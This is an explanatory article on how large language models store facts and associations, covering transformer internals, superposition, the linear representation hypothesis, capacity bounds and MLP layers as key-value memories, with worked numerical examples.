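# How language models store associations, and what probing their outputs can reveal

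## What a language model computes and what it could mean to store an association

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each piece of text that could come next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this computation. Developers train the network on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. These predictions come to reflect many facts about the world. For example, a trained model gives "basketball" a high probability after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", although nobody entered that fact by hand and the model contains no sentence stating it.

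An association is a learned link that makes one thing raise the probability of another in the model's output. Some associations are true facts, some are false, and many are only patterns of language in the training text. Some researchers study how a model stores associations through mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Others study only the model's answers. Either way, to correct a false fact or remove a private one, researchers first have to say what it would mean for the model to store it, and that depends on what the model computes.

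### From prompt to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because it is small and its dimensions are public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives most of the sizes that follow.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" becomes six tokens, one per word, not counting the marker that some models add at the start. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 numbered entries, according to *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025).

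The embedding matrix turns each token's number into a vector, a list of 4,096 values. It has one row per vocabulary entry, for a total of about 525 million weights. The operation is a table lookup, in which the number for "Jordan" selects the "Jordan" row. Each row represents a token rather than a particular person or place, so the model uses the same row for the basketball player, the country and the river.

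From here on the model keeps one vector of 4,096 values at each of the six positions. Researchers call that running vector the residual stream. Each of the 32 layers reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez and colleagues write a layer as two additions, where h is the residual stream before the layer:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

(They leave out the steps that rescale the vector before each component.) Each component only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the components have added so far.

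Attn, the attention step, is the only step that moves information between positions. It consists of 32 attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 128 numbers. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at another, divides by the square root of 128, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights form a 6 × 6 grid in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights and projects the result back up to 4,096 numbers. The position of "Jordan" can therefore receive information from "Michael", and "of" can receive information from both, but "Michael" can receive nothing from "Jordan" because "Jordan" comes after it.

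The MLP layer (the name stands for multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. In the original transformer it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, the neurons. The function σ switches many of them off or scales them down, and W₂ turns the result into a vector of the original length. A printout of Llama 3 8B's layers in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) shows that the model expands 4,096 values into 14,336 neurons and uses three matrices instead of two. It uses the extra matrix to compute a second list of 14,336 numbers and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. From the matrix shapes, the MLPs have about 176 million weights per layer and 5.6 billion over 32 layers, or about 70 per cent of the whole model. This is one reason people tend to look for stored facts there first.

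After the last layer only the vector at the final position, "of", matters for the next token. The unembedding matrix, again 128,256 × 4,096, takes the dot product of that vector with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives 128,256 scores, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logit for "basketball" exceeds the logit for "baseball" by 3, "basketball" is about twenty times as probable, because e³ is roughly 20. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again to get the next one.

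| Object | Shape | Size in Llama 3 8B for six tokens | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | vocabulary × width | 128,256 × 4,096 | weights |
| Residual stream at one layer | positions × width | 6 × 4,096 | activations |
| Query matrix of one head | head size × width | 128 × 4,096 | weights |
| Attention grid of one head | positions × positions | 6 × 6 | activations |
| MLP matrices of one layer | three, each linking width and neurons | 3 × (4,096 × 14,336) | weights |
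| MLP neurons of one layer | positions × neurons | 6 × 14,336 | activations |
| Unembedding matrix | vocabulary × width | 128,256 × 4,096 | weights |
| Output probabilities | vocabulary | 128,256 | activations |

Language models use the same parts at very different sizes. Pythia-70m, a small model whose internals researchers often study, has 6 layers and a width of 512, while the largest Llama 3 has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Vocabulary size varies too. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 248,320 entries for Qwen3.5-4B, a recent model with half as many weights as Llama 3 8B. The biggest difference in design is in the MLP layers. *LIMINAL* (2025) describes how most layers of DeepSeek-V3 replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of many smaller MLPs of which only a few process each token.

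### Weights, activations and three meanings of "stores"

The last column of the table matters most for what follows. Training sets the weights, and after that they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and each new prompt. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) usefully keeps the two in separate tables, headed "Weights" and "States". A program may keep some activations for the length of a conversation to save computation, but it can discard and recompute them at any time, whereas recomputing the weights would require training the model again.

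So the sentence "the model stores the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball" has at least three readings.

It may be a claim about the weights: training on text about Jordan left them different from what they would otherwise have been, in such a way that the right input leads to "basketball". Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes this as a standing disposition, which is there whether or not the model is processing anything about Jordan. In the simplest idealised case, Beckmann notes, a single weight could carry it, by linking a "Michael Jordan" feature to a "basketball player" feature. (A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations.)

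The claim that a model stores an association may also refer to its activations. While the model processes a prompt related to basketball, a pattern that corresponds to basketball appears in the residual stream, and a researcher with the right tool can find it. The pattern does not appear when the prompt is about soup.

Or the claim may concern behaviour only: ask about Jordan's sport in any reasonable way, and the model answers "basketball".

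A model can easily satisfy one of these readings without satisfying another. Suppose a prompt says that an invented athlete plays basketball and then asks for her sport. The model will very likely answer correctly, and its activations must carry the information from one sentence to the next, but its weights contain nothing about her. Similarly, a model that answers "football" for every Brazilian athlete will often be right, even without a link in its weights between any particular player and the sport. The weights can also contain a link that the wording of a question does not trigger, so a wrong answer shows only that this prompt failed, not that the fact is missing.

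Popular explanations tend to conflate the different meanings of "store". *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, includes a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database". According to the card, knowledge "does not get stored as such anywhere" and the answer "just comes from probabilities". This is right as a warning against imagining a shelf of documents, but the probabilities are computed from the prompt and the weights. The weights are a file of several gigabytes that stays on disk and, apart from rounding, will give the same logits for the same prompt next year. The file therefore holds something lasting, though not as a separate record for each fact.

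### Facts and habits

To study facts systematically, researchers usually write each one as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball) or (Canada, has capital, Ottawa). The same triplet can be worded in different ways. "Jordan's sport is", "Michael Jordan made his name playing" and the original prompt all express the same subject and relation, and are completed by the same object. Because a triplet is either true or false, a researcher can turn it into a sentence with a blank at the end and mark the model's completion right or wrong.

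A statistical association has no correct answer to check the model against. Many models give "she" a higher probability after "The nurse picked up the chart because" than after "The engineer picked up the chart because". The sentence does not say who the nurse is, so no fact makes "she" correct. The model has learned that "nurse" and "she" often appeared together in its training text. Researchers can measure this association by calculating how much the probability of "she" rises when "nurse" replaces "engineer" in the prompt.

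The model learns both kinds of association in the same way, through training that rewards better prediction of the next token and doesn't label anything as "fact" or "habit". Beckmann similarly observes that some links in the weights are factual, meaning they could have been otherwise (Jordan could have stuck with baseball), while others are conceptual, such as the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried", which follows from the word's meaning. Some links are also wrong, since the mechanism that retrieves a link works the same way whether or not the link is correct.

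A single answer can also reflect both a fact and a habit. Part of the probability on "basketball" may come from a link specific to Jordan, and part from how common basketball is among famous American athletes. One correct completion doesn't show how much each contributes, but comparing it with the completions for other names helps separate them.

### What a database would guarantee

People naturally picture stored knowledge as a database, and they often unknowingly expect a language model to offer the same things. The modern database goes back to Edgar Codd at IBM. Getting data out of the systems of the 1960s often took a specialist and a program written for the purpose. IBM's *The relational database* recounts that in 1970 Codd proposed an architecture that would let people retrieve information without knowing how the machine physically stored it.

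In a well-designed database, each fact has one record. Michael Jordan the basketball player has a different identifier from Michael I. Jordan the computer scientist, and one row links the player's identifier to a sport. Changing that row changes only that fact. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) proposes giving AI systems this type of memory, in which each fact is individually identifiable, directly retrievable and independently verifiable.

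The answer also doesn't depend on how the question is phrased, provided that each phrasing translates into the same query, because every query about Jordan's sport reads the same row. The row can be looked up by player or by sport, so a search for Jordan returns basketball and a search for basketball players returns Jordan.

Finally, deletion is clean. Remove the row and the fact is gone, and one can check that it is gone by searching what remains.

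Real databases meet this standard only when their designers have been careful. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) tests language models that look facts up in an external database of triplets. The test deletes a target fact and then confirms that no equivalent triplet remains. In one variant, the database also contains decoys, such as a triplet that gives Washington, D.C. as the seat of government of the "Government of United States". Deleting only the obvious entry for the capital would leave the answer stored under another name. Clean deletion therefore depends on having one record per fact, or at least on finding every copy.

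When one of these models still answers correctly after the deletion, the experimenters can check a log of what it retrieved to see whether the answer came from the database. The weights contain no list of entries to search, which is the difficulty with ordinary language models. To find out what the weights store, experimenters can ask the model more questions or try to understand the weights themselves.

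### Distributed representation

The main alternative to the database picture, distributed representation, is much older than the transformer. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network of simple units can represent entities. A local representation uses one unit for each entity, so the network's layout mirrors the structure of its knowledge. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

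They contrasted this with a filing cabinet and a computer database. In a distributed memory, an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere. The network can re-create it because learning has changed the strengths of the connections (now called weights). But each connection helps to store many patterns, so they wrote that it is impossible to point to the place where one memory is stored. They also saw no sharp line between remembering and plausible reconstruction. On their account, a false memory is a pattern that the network settles into because of how its connections store several other things.

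Items stored this way therefore interfere with each other, which Hinton and colleagues saw mostly as an advantage. Training such a network on the fact that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas like onions, because the two animals have similar patterns and so share connections. Adding the same fact to a database would leave the entry for gorillas unchanged. Sharing connections helps the network generalise from few examples but makes it harder to edit one fact without changing related ones.

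*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) applied this idea to triplets of the form (person 1, relationship, person 2), taken from two family trees of twelve people each. The network learned to produce the third term from the first two. Hinton explained that a network of this type can store facts through "micro-inferences". For example, if the first person is old and the relationship normally holds between people of the same age, then the second person is old. A unit that computes this inference helps with many marriages without recording any particular one. It also helps the network produce a sensible guess about the husband of a woman it has barely encountered, which a table of marriages could not do. The same weights therefore held both facts and statistical regularities.

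*Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a later set of lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, suggests a practical use for the difference. A network trained on a database of millions of triplets could pick out the very unlikely ones, which are good candidates for errors. This would work only if the network had learned regularities from the records, since a perfect copy of the database would not distinguish the errors from the correct triplets.

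None of this was evidence about language models, which did not yet exist in their present form. The 1986 arguments concerned what networks could do, and the simulations were tiny. Hinton and colleagues expected a network to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, with patterns spread out within each module rather than across the whole network. They described this scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A transformer could store facts this way, confined to certain layers but impossible to separate within them.

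## Why concepts are spread across many activations

The most direct way to look for a concept inside a model is to watch one neuron at a time and note which inputs activate it. A basketball neuron, if there were one, would have a high value on text about basketball and a value near zero on everything else. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in the brain a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. The term began as a joke, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026). The best-known real candidate, a human neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

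Some neurons in language models come close to detecting a single concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million weights and by 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion, so the larger model hardly depended on the neuron that was switched off.

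Many other neurons, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several concepts that have no obvious connection. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation changes the model's behaviour on each concept. This causal requirement is useful because people easily find themes. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021, cited in Shi and colleagues) collected the inputs that scored highest on randomly chosen directions and saw coherent patterns about as often as they did for trained neurons.

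A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the layer's features don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "French" and "basketball". It could give each feature its own neuron. It could also represent French by the direction (1, 1) and basketball by the direction (−1, 1), so that both neurons respond to both features. Because these directions are at right angles, half the sum of the two neurons' activations still gives the strength of French, and half their difference gives the strength of basketball. The layer holds the same information either way, but the second arrangement is confusing to read one neuron at a time.

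Researchers have some reason to expect individual neurons in an MLP layer to be meaningful, because the function σ acts on each one separately. No such function acts on the residual stream, so one could rotate all of its coordinates, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same output. Since there is no particular reason to expect a single entry in the residual stream to mean anything, researchers look instead for directions, which are fixed proportions across many entries.

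### Adding features and reading them back

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model gives each feature a direction and represents several features at once by adding their directions together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as

f = Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ

Here f is the vector of d activations at one layer. There are m features, zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text, and aᵢ is the direction of that feature. For a French article about basketball, f would be the French direction plus the basketball direction plus the directions of the article's other features.

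To read feature i back, a later layer (or a researcher) can take the dot product of f with a readout vector bᵢ. Substituting the sum for f gives

bᵢ · f = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ)

If bᵢ has the right length, bᵢ · aᵢ equals 1 and the first term is the strength of feature i. The remaining sum is interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with the readout. Suppose the basketball readout has a dot product of 0.1 with the direction for Chicago. A text about Chicago architecture that doesn't mention basketball will then give a basketball reading of 0.1.

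Interference can be zero everywhere if and only if the number of features, m, is no greater than the number of dimensions, d. The products bᵢ · aⱼ form an m × m table, which would be the identity matrix if there were no interference. The identity matrix has rank m, but a table of dot products between vectors with d entries has rank at most d.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), proposed that networks accept some interference in order to represent more features than they have dimensions. They called this superposition. Among the arrangements that appeared in their small trained networks was one that fits three features into a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

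a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. In this example, each direction is also used to read out its own feature, and each active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | Activation vector | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
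| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the raw readings for the two absent features are negative instead of zero. ReLU, a common choice for σ, replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes all three readings correct. When features 1 and 2 are active, interference halves both of their readings, but after ReLU they are still the only two that are nonzero. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the layer looks exactly as it would if no feature were present, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

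Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three appears in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others. Then 99 per cent of the inputs that contain any of them contain only one, and all three coincide once in a million inputs. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third would instead produce an error on one input in a hundred. Overlap is therefore practical when features are sparse, meaning that few of the possible features are active on any one input. Language seems to have this property, since a given sentence covers very few of the possible topics.

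In a larger space some overlaps are positive, so cutting off at zero is not enough. Adding a small negative bias before ReLU pushes weak positive interference below zero too, but it also slightly shrinks the true readings. In the MLP layer of the original transformer, each row of W₁ can act as a readout vector, b₁ supplies the bias, and σ is the ReLU.

Elhage and colleagues found their arrangements by training networks to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it with a ReLU. They varied how rare and how important the features were. The networks gave some features their own dimension, made others share, and dropped the rest. The features that shared formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, though Shi and colleagues note that the shapes change with the training objective and the statistics of the features. Sharing also made the networks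 easier to attack, because an adversary can slightly activate many features whose interference pushes one reading in the same direction. Vulnerability to such inputs more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Representing a feature is different from reading it

In the table, all active features had equal strength. If feature 1 instead has strength 1 and feature 2 only 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. ReLU then sets feature 2's reading to zero, although the feature is present.

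The activations still represent feature 2, although a simple readout does not recover it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions to represent red, green and blue. They point out that if at most two of the colours may be mixed, with no negative amounts, every point in the plane corresponds to only one mixture. A decoder that searched for that mixture would recover 1 and 0.4 exactly. If all three colours may be mixed, different mixtures can land on the same point, as a dark red and a medium salmon do.

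Garg and colleagues show how much this distinction matters for capacity. They separate linear representation, where f is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a single dot product recovers each feature to within a tolerance ε. They then ask how many dimensions a layer needs for m features when at most k are active at once.

If the decoder can be arbitrarily complex, about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder searches all the combinations of features that could have produced f for the one with the smallest total strength, which a network layer cannot do in one step.

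If every feature must be readable by a dot product, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k². Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, ignoring constants that depend on ε. Doubling k, the number of active features, therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear decoding, but only about doubles those needed for an unrestricted decoder.

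The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions, with every entry equal to plus or minus 1/√d. In a large space, such directions are nearly at right angles. If every pair has an overlap smaller than ε/k, then k active features can cause a total interference of at most ε. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, a million random directions have a better than 98 per cent chance of all overlapping by less than 1/8. Any four features can then be active together with every reading within 0.5 of the true value, which is close enough to tell features that are fully on from features that are off.

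For the lower limit, Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, any large enough group of features contains a pair with a sizeable overlap. They then use a counting argument to show that some readout overlaps noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so if those k features are active together, their interference adds up instead of cancelling, and the reading fails.

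Despite the k² requirement, linear decoding allows a layer to hold a very large number of features. The total m appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k, the possible number of features grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of features that can be active at the same time is much more limited.

The k² requirement remains even when the readout applies a threshold. For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound when the readout includes a bias and an increasing activation function. Such a function preserves the order of the dot products, so it can separate "present" from "absent" only where the dot products already ranked them correctly.

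These bounds are consistent with the three-feature example, where ReLU helped so much, because they cover every possible combination of k features, including the worst one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study both the worst case and the random case for a ReLU readout. In the worst case, their guarantees hold for up to about √d active features with specially designed directions. When the active features are selected at random, the guarantees hold for up to about d/log m. In the Llama-sized example, 25 random active features would typically produce interference of only about 0.08, because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. Real text lies between the two cases, since the features in a sentence are neither random nor chosen to maximize interference.

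A poor score from a linear readout does not show that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible example, in which one neuron carries two features by taking the value z₁ − z₂. If both features are rare, ReLU recovers each almost perfectly, z₁ from the neuron's positive values and z₂ from its negative values. But the best linear readout leaves half the variation in each feature unexplained, no matter how rare they are.

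A feature also doesn't have to be read along the direction that represents it. Suppose a layer represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (1, 1), which overlap substantially. The readouts (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1) for happy still separate them perfectly. Only overlap between one feature's readout and another feature's direction causes interference. The best vector for detecting cats may therefore differ from the best vector to add to the activations to make the model talk about cats.

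### Features that occur together

The features in the simplest toy networks occurred independently, but real concepts are correlated. For example, text that mentions December is more likely than other text to mention Christmas, and a network can use such correlations.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on lists of which of 10,000 possible words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The networks had to compress each list into far fewer numbers, then reconstruct it. Because the words themselves were the features, the researchers knew which features the networks had to represent, which they would not know in a language model.

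The networks placed "December" and "Christmas" in similar directions, so interference from "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas" when both were present. If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancelled and did not produce a false "Christmas". The effect was stronger for "Beatles". The network reconstructed the word very badly when given it alone, but much better in real passages, because related words contributed to the reconstruction. Context improved the result for 81 per cent of the passages containing "Beatles". When a similar context appeared without the word, the bias and ReLU suppressed the false positive.

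Interference of this type works much like an association. Words that usually accompany "Beatles" push the network towards it because their directions overlap with its own. The network stores no separate link between them. Hinton and colleagues described the same effect in 1986, using chimpanzees and gorillas as their example.

Prieto and colleagues found that related words shared directions more when the researchers allowed fewer dimensions or penalised large weights during training, since sharing directions needs smaller weights than keeping all the words apart. Related words then formed clusters, and the months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears in more passages with February than with August. Similar clusters and circles also appear inside language models. The idea that features are independent and push each other apart does not explain these shapes.

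### Features that are curves or surfaces

A circle of months raises a harder problem for the hypothesis that each feature is one direction. The model may have twelve month features that happen to form a circle, or it may have a single feature, the time of year, whose values run around the circle.

Engels and colleagues found circular representations of days and months in language models. Swapping the activations in the plane of the circle changed the models' answers on two tasks, so the models use that plane. Shi and colleagues still treat the interpretation as contested, because correlated one-directional features can also form a circle when packed into a small space.

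Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the things in the pattern occur together in the data. If they do, correlation may explain the shape; otherwise, the model is probably representing a quantity. They trained a small network to judge the relative positions of American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations to exploit. The network still developed directions for the two map coordinates, and plotting the cities along them reproduced the map. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only these directions, and to 22 per cent when they removed only these directions.

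A quantity need not lie along a straight line either. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) replaces each term zᵢaᵢ in the sum with a point on a curve or surface, called a manifold. Different concepts still add together, but each concept's manifold may bend through several dimensions. If the years lay evenly along a straight line, a dot product could measure only how late a year is, but when the line bends, a dot product with a different vector can single out the 1970s.

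Modell tested this on Llama 2-7b, an older open model from Meta, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. In the middle layers, release dates lay along a curve that roughly separated the decades. In a similar analysis of 17,381 American places, a surface separated many of the states. Modell then moved the activations along the time curve, and this influenced which release year the model gave for a work, so the model's answers depend on the curve.

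These cases are evidence against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept is best represented by a single direction. The weak version, that some concepts are best represented this way, has a lot of support. Barez and colleagues conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

### How sure is superposition in large models?

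Superposition would explain both polysemantic neurons and how a model a few thousand dimensions wide can write about far more things than it has dimensions. But Barez and colleagues judge that in large language models it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. The features' directions may be rotated relative to the neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) also showed that, even in networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own, the random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and training then left them there. Sparse autoencoders and other methods that break activations into many directions don't settle whether superposition is present, because they can find interpretable directions even without it.

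The most direct evidence would be recovering more than d separate features from a layer with d dimensions. This is easy in a toy network, where the researchers chose the features, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Gurnee and colleagues, in the study that found the French neurons, came closer than most. In early layers, they found neurons that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed, as one would expect if many features shared a few neurons. They took this as a sign of superposition, but did not try to show that the features outnumbered the neurons.

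The mathematics shows that a layer could work this way, and the toy networks show that ordinary training can produce the arrangement. Large models probably use it to some extent, but how much and for which features is still unknown.

### Spread over neurons and spread over layers

Everything so far concerns the activations at one layer and one token position. A concept may involve thousands of neurons and still be confined to a single layer. Researchers can easily mistake such a concept for one that extends over several layers, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until something cancels it. Finding "basketball" in twenty layers may therefore mean only that one layer wrote it. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a chain of seven features in successive layers and could replace it with features that began at the first of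 those layers.

Several layers may also build up a feature jointly. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) used a method that looks for features in all layers at once and found many that were substantially present in most layers, including some that changed direction across layers. Their data could mean that each layer contributes a part of the feature, but they fit equally with one early layer forming the feature and later layers amplifying it.

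The capacity results do not help settle this question, since they apply to a single vector of d activations. Shi and colleagues found no published limit for features distributed over several layers. A researcher who examines only one layer may miss part of a feature that the model has not finished computing by that layer.

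## How weights hold associations

A model computes its activations afresh for every prompt, so its weights have to produce the direction for "basketball" each time a prompt asks about Michael Jordan's sport. They could do this by acting as an associative memory, a matrix that returns a stored output vector when given the matching input vector. Teuvo Kohonen described such memories in 1972, and much of the theory of how transformers store facts builds on them.

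### A matrix that stores pairs

Call each input vector a key, k, and the output vector that belongs with it a value, v. Multiplying a value, written as a column, by its key, written as a row, gives a matrix. To store several pairs, add up their matrices:

W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Multiplying W by a query vector q then gives

Wq = Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ

The memory returns a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted in proportion to how well its key matches the query.

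Suppose the key for Michael Jordan is k₁ = (1, 0) and the key for Babe Ruth, the baseball player, is k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The keys overlap, as they might if both contain a direction for "famous American athlete". The values v₁ and v₂ are the directions for "basketball" and "baseball". Since k₁ · k₁ = 1 and k₂ · k₁ = 0.6, querying the memory with Jordan's key returns

Wk₁ = v₁ + 0.6v₂

If the two values have length 1 and are at right angles, basketball scores 1 and baseball scores 0.6. The right answer scores higher, but the output also contains some baseball, and this unwanted part is the crosstalk.

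With v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), the memory's four numbers are 1.08 and 0.64 in the top row and 0.44 and −0.48 in the bottom row. The 1.08 is the sum of 0.6 from Jordan and 0.48 from Ruth, so nobody could read either fact from it alone. Subtracting v₂k₂ᵀ would still remove Ruth's fact and leave Jordan's intact, but this requires knowing both of Ruth's vectors.

Ordinary training produces sums of this form, because each step of gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a column times a row for each input vector. The row is that input vector, and the column reflects the error at the matrix's output.

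### More pairs than dimensions

A different 2 × 2 matrix would return v₁ and v₂ without any crosstalk, and in general a d × d matrix can do this for up to d keys. But a language model can work with some crosstalk, because the right answer only has to score higher than every other answer. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) works out how many pairs a matrix can store by this looser standard when the keys and values point in random directions.

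When the query is a stored key, the right value scores about 1. Every other pair adds crosstalk equal to the overlap between its key and the query times the overlap between its value and the value being scored. Overlaps between random directions are typically about 1/√d, so each pair adds about 1/d, with a random sign. Across N pairs, these contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √N/d. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, 100,000 pairs would typically produce crosstalk of only 0.08, although there are 24 times as many pairs as dimensions.

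Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of pairs the matrix can store can grow in proportion to d², the number of weights in it, up to logarithmic factors. If the keys all had to be at right angles to each other, the limit would be d. Overlap between keys therefore lets the matrix store more pairs, much as overlap between features lets a layer represent more of them.

This proof assumes that every key has a different value, but facts often share values. Thousands of players, for example, share the value "basketball". When the query is a baseball player's key, each basketball player adds 1/√d to the basketball score, because the key overlap isn't multiplied by a second small number. With about 4,096 basketball players, the total is typically as large as the signal. Shared values can therefore reduce the capacity of this simple sum to about d.

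### MLP layers as key-value memories

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers work as memories of this kind. Writing out the MLP formula one neuron at a time shows the resemblance:

MLP(h) = b₂ + Σⱼ σ(wⱼ · h + bⱼ) vⱼ

Here wⱼ is row j of the first matrix, W₁, and vⱼ is column j of the second, W₂. The row is a key that detects a pattern in the residual stream. The column is the value that the neuron adds to the stream when the pattern is present.

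Unlike the single matrix, the MLP applies a function σ between key and value, which can remove crosstalk just as it removes interference between features. Suppose the keys for Jordan and Ruth are two rows of W₁, and each neuron has a ReLU and a bias of −0.6. Jordan's key then activates his neuron by 0.4 and Ruth's by zero, so the output is 0.4v₁, with no contribution from the value for baseball.

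The function σ also lets a layer combine a subject with a relation. For example, a layer could store three facts with one neuron each: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Marie Curie worked in Paris, and Édith Piaf was born in Paris. Each neuron's key is the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector. The subject and relation vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. When the query is "Marie Curie" plus "born in", the Warsaw neuron matches both parts and scores 2, while each Paris neuron matches one part and scores 1. Without σ, the two Paris scores would add up to 2 and tie with Warsaw. If σ squares each score, Warsaw gets 4 and Paris gets 2.

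In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) build an MLP on this principle, with extra neurons that return the subject or the relation when given the other two parts of a triplet. This design is easy to understand but wasteful. Llama 3 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so at one fact per neuron it could store only that many facts, using 12,288 weights for each.

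### Packing facts into an MLP

The number of possible sets of facts limits how efficiently a layer can store them. If each of K keys can have any of V values, there are V^K possible sets, so recording one of them takes at least K log₂ V bits. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must therefore grow at least as fast as K log V.

Nichani and colleagues come fairly close to this limit by using every neuron to store every fact. In the simplest version of their argument, W₁ is random and only W₂ depends on the facts. The layer then behaves like the single-matrix memory, except that it raises each key overlap to a power. At the fifth power, the overlap of 0.6 between Jordan and Ruth shrinks to 0.08, while Jordan's overlap with his own key stays at 1. The number of facts can grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, but the proof allows for a large logarithmic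 factor.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, removed that factor. A value vector contains far more numbers than are needed to identify the value, and reproducing all 4,096 of them for every key would take about 4,096 weights per fact. Their MLP instead maps each key to a short code, whose length grows only as log V, and a random matrix expands the code to full width. The result only roughly matches the intended output, but random projections approximately preserve dot products, so the right value still scores highest. Each number in the code takes about two weights per key, so the total number of weights grows as K log V.

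The code must be longer if many of the values are bunched together, because they are harder to separate. Dugan and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call decodability, which explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in how large an MLP had to be, for both constructed and trained MLPs. The number of weights needed grows at the same rate in both, but trained MLPs stored the same facts with about a twentieth as many weights.

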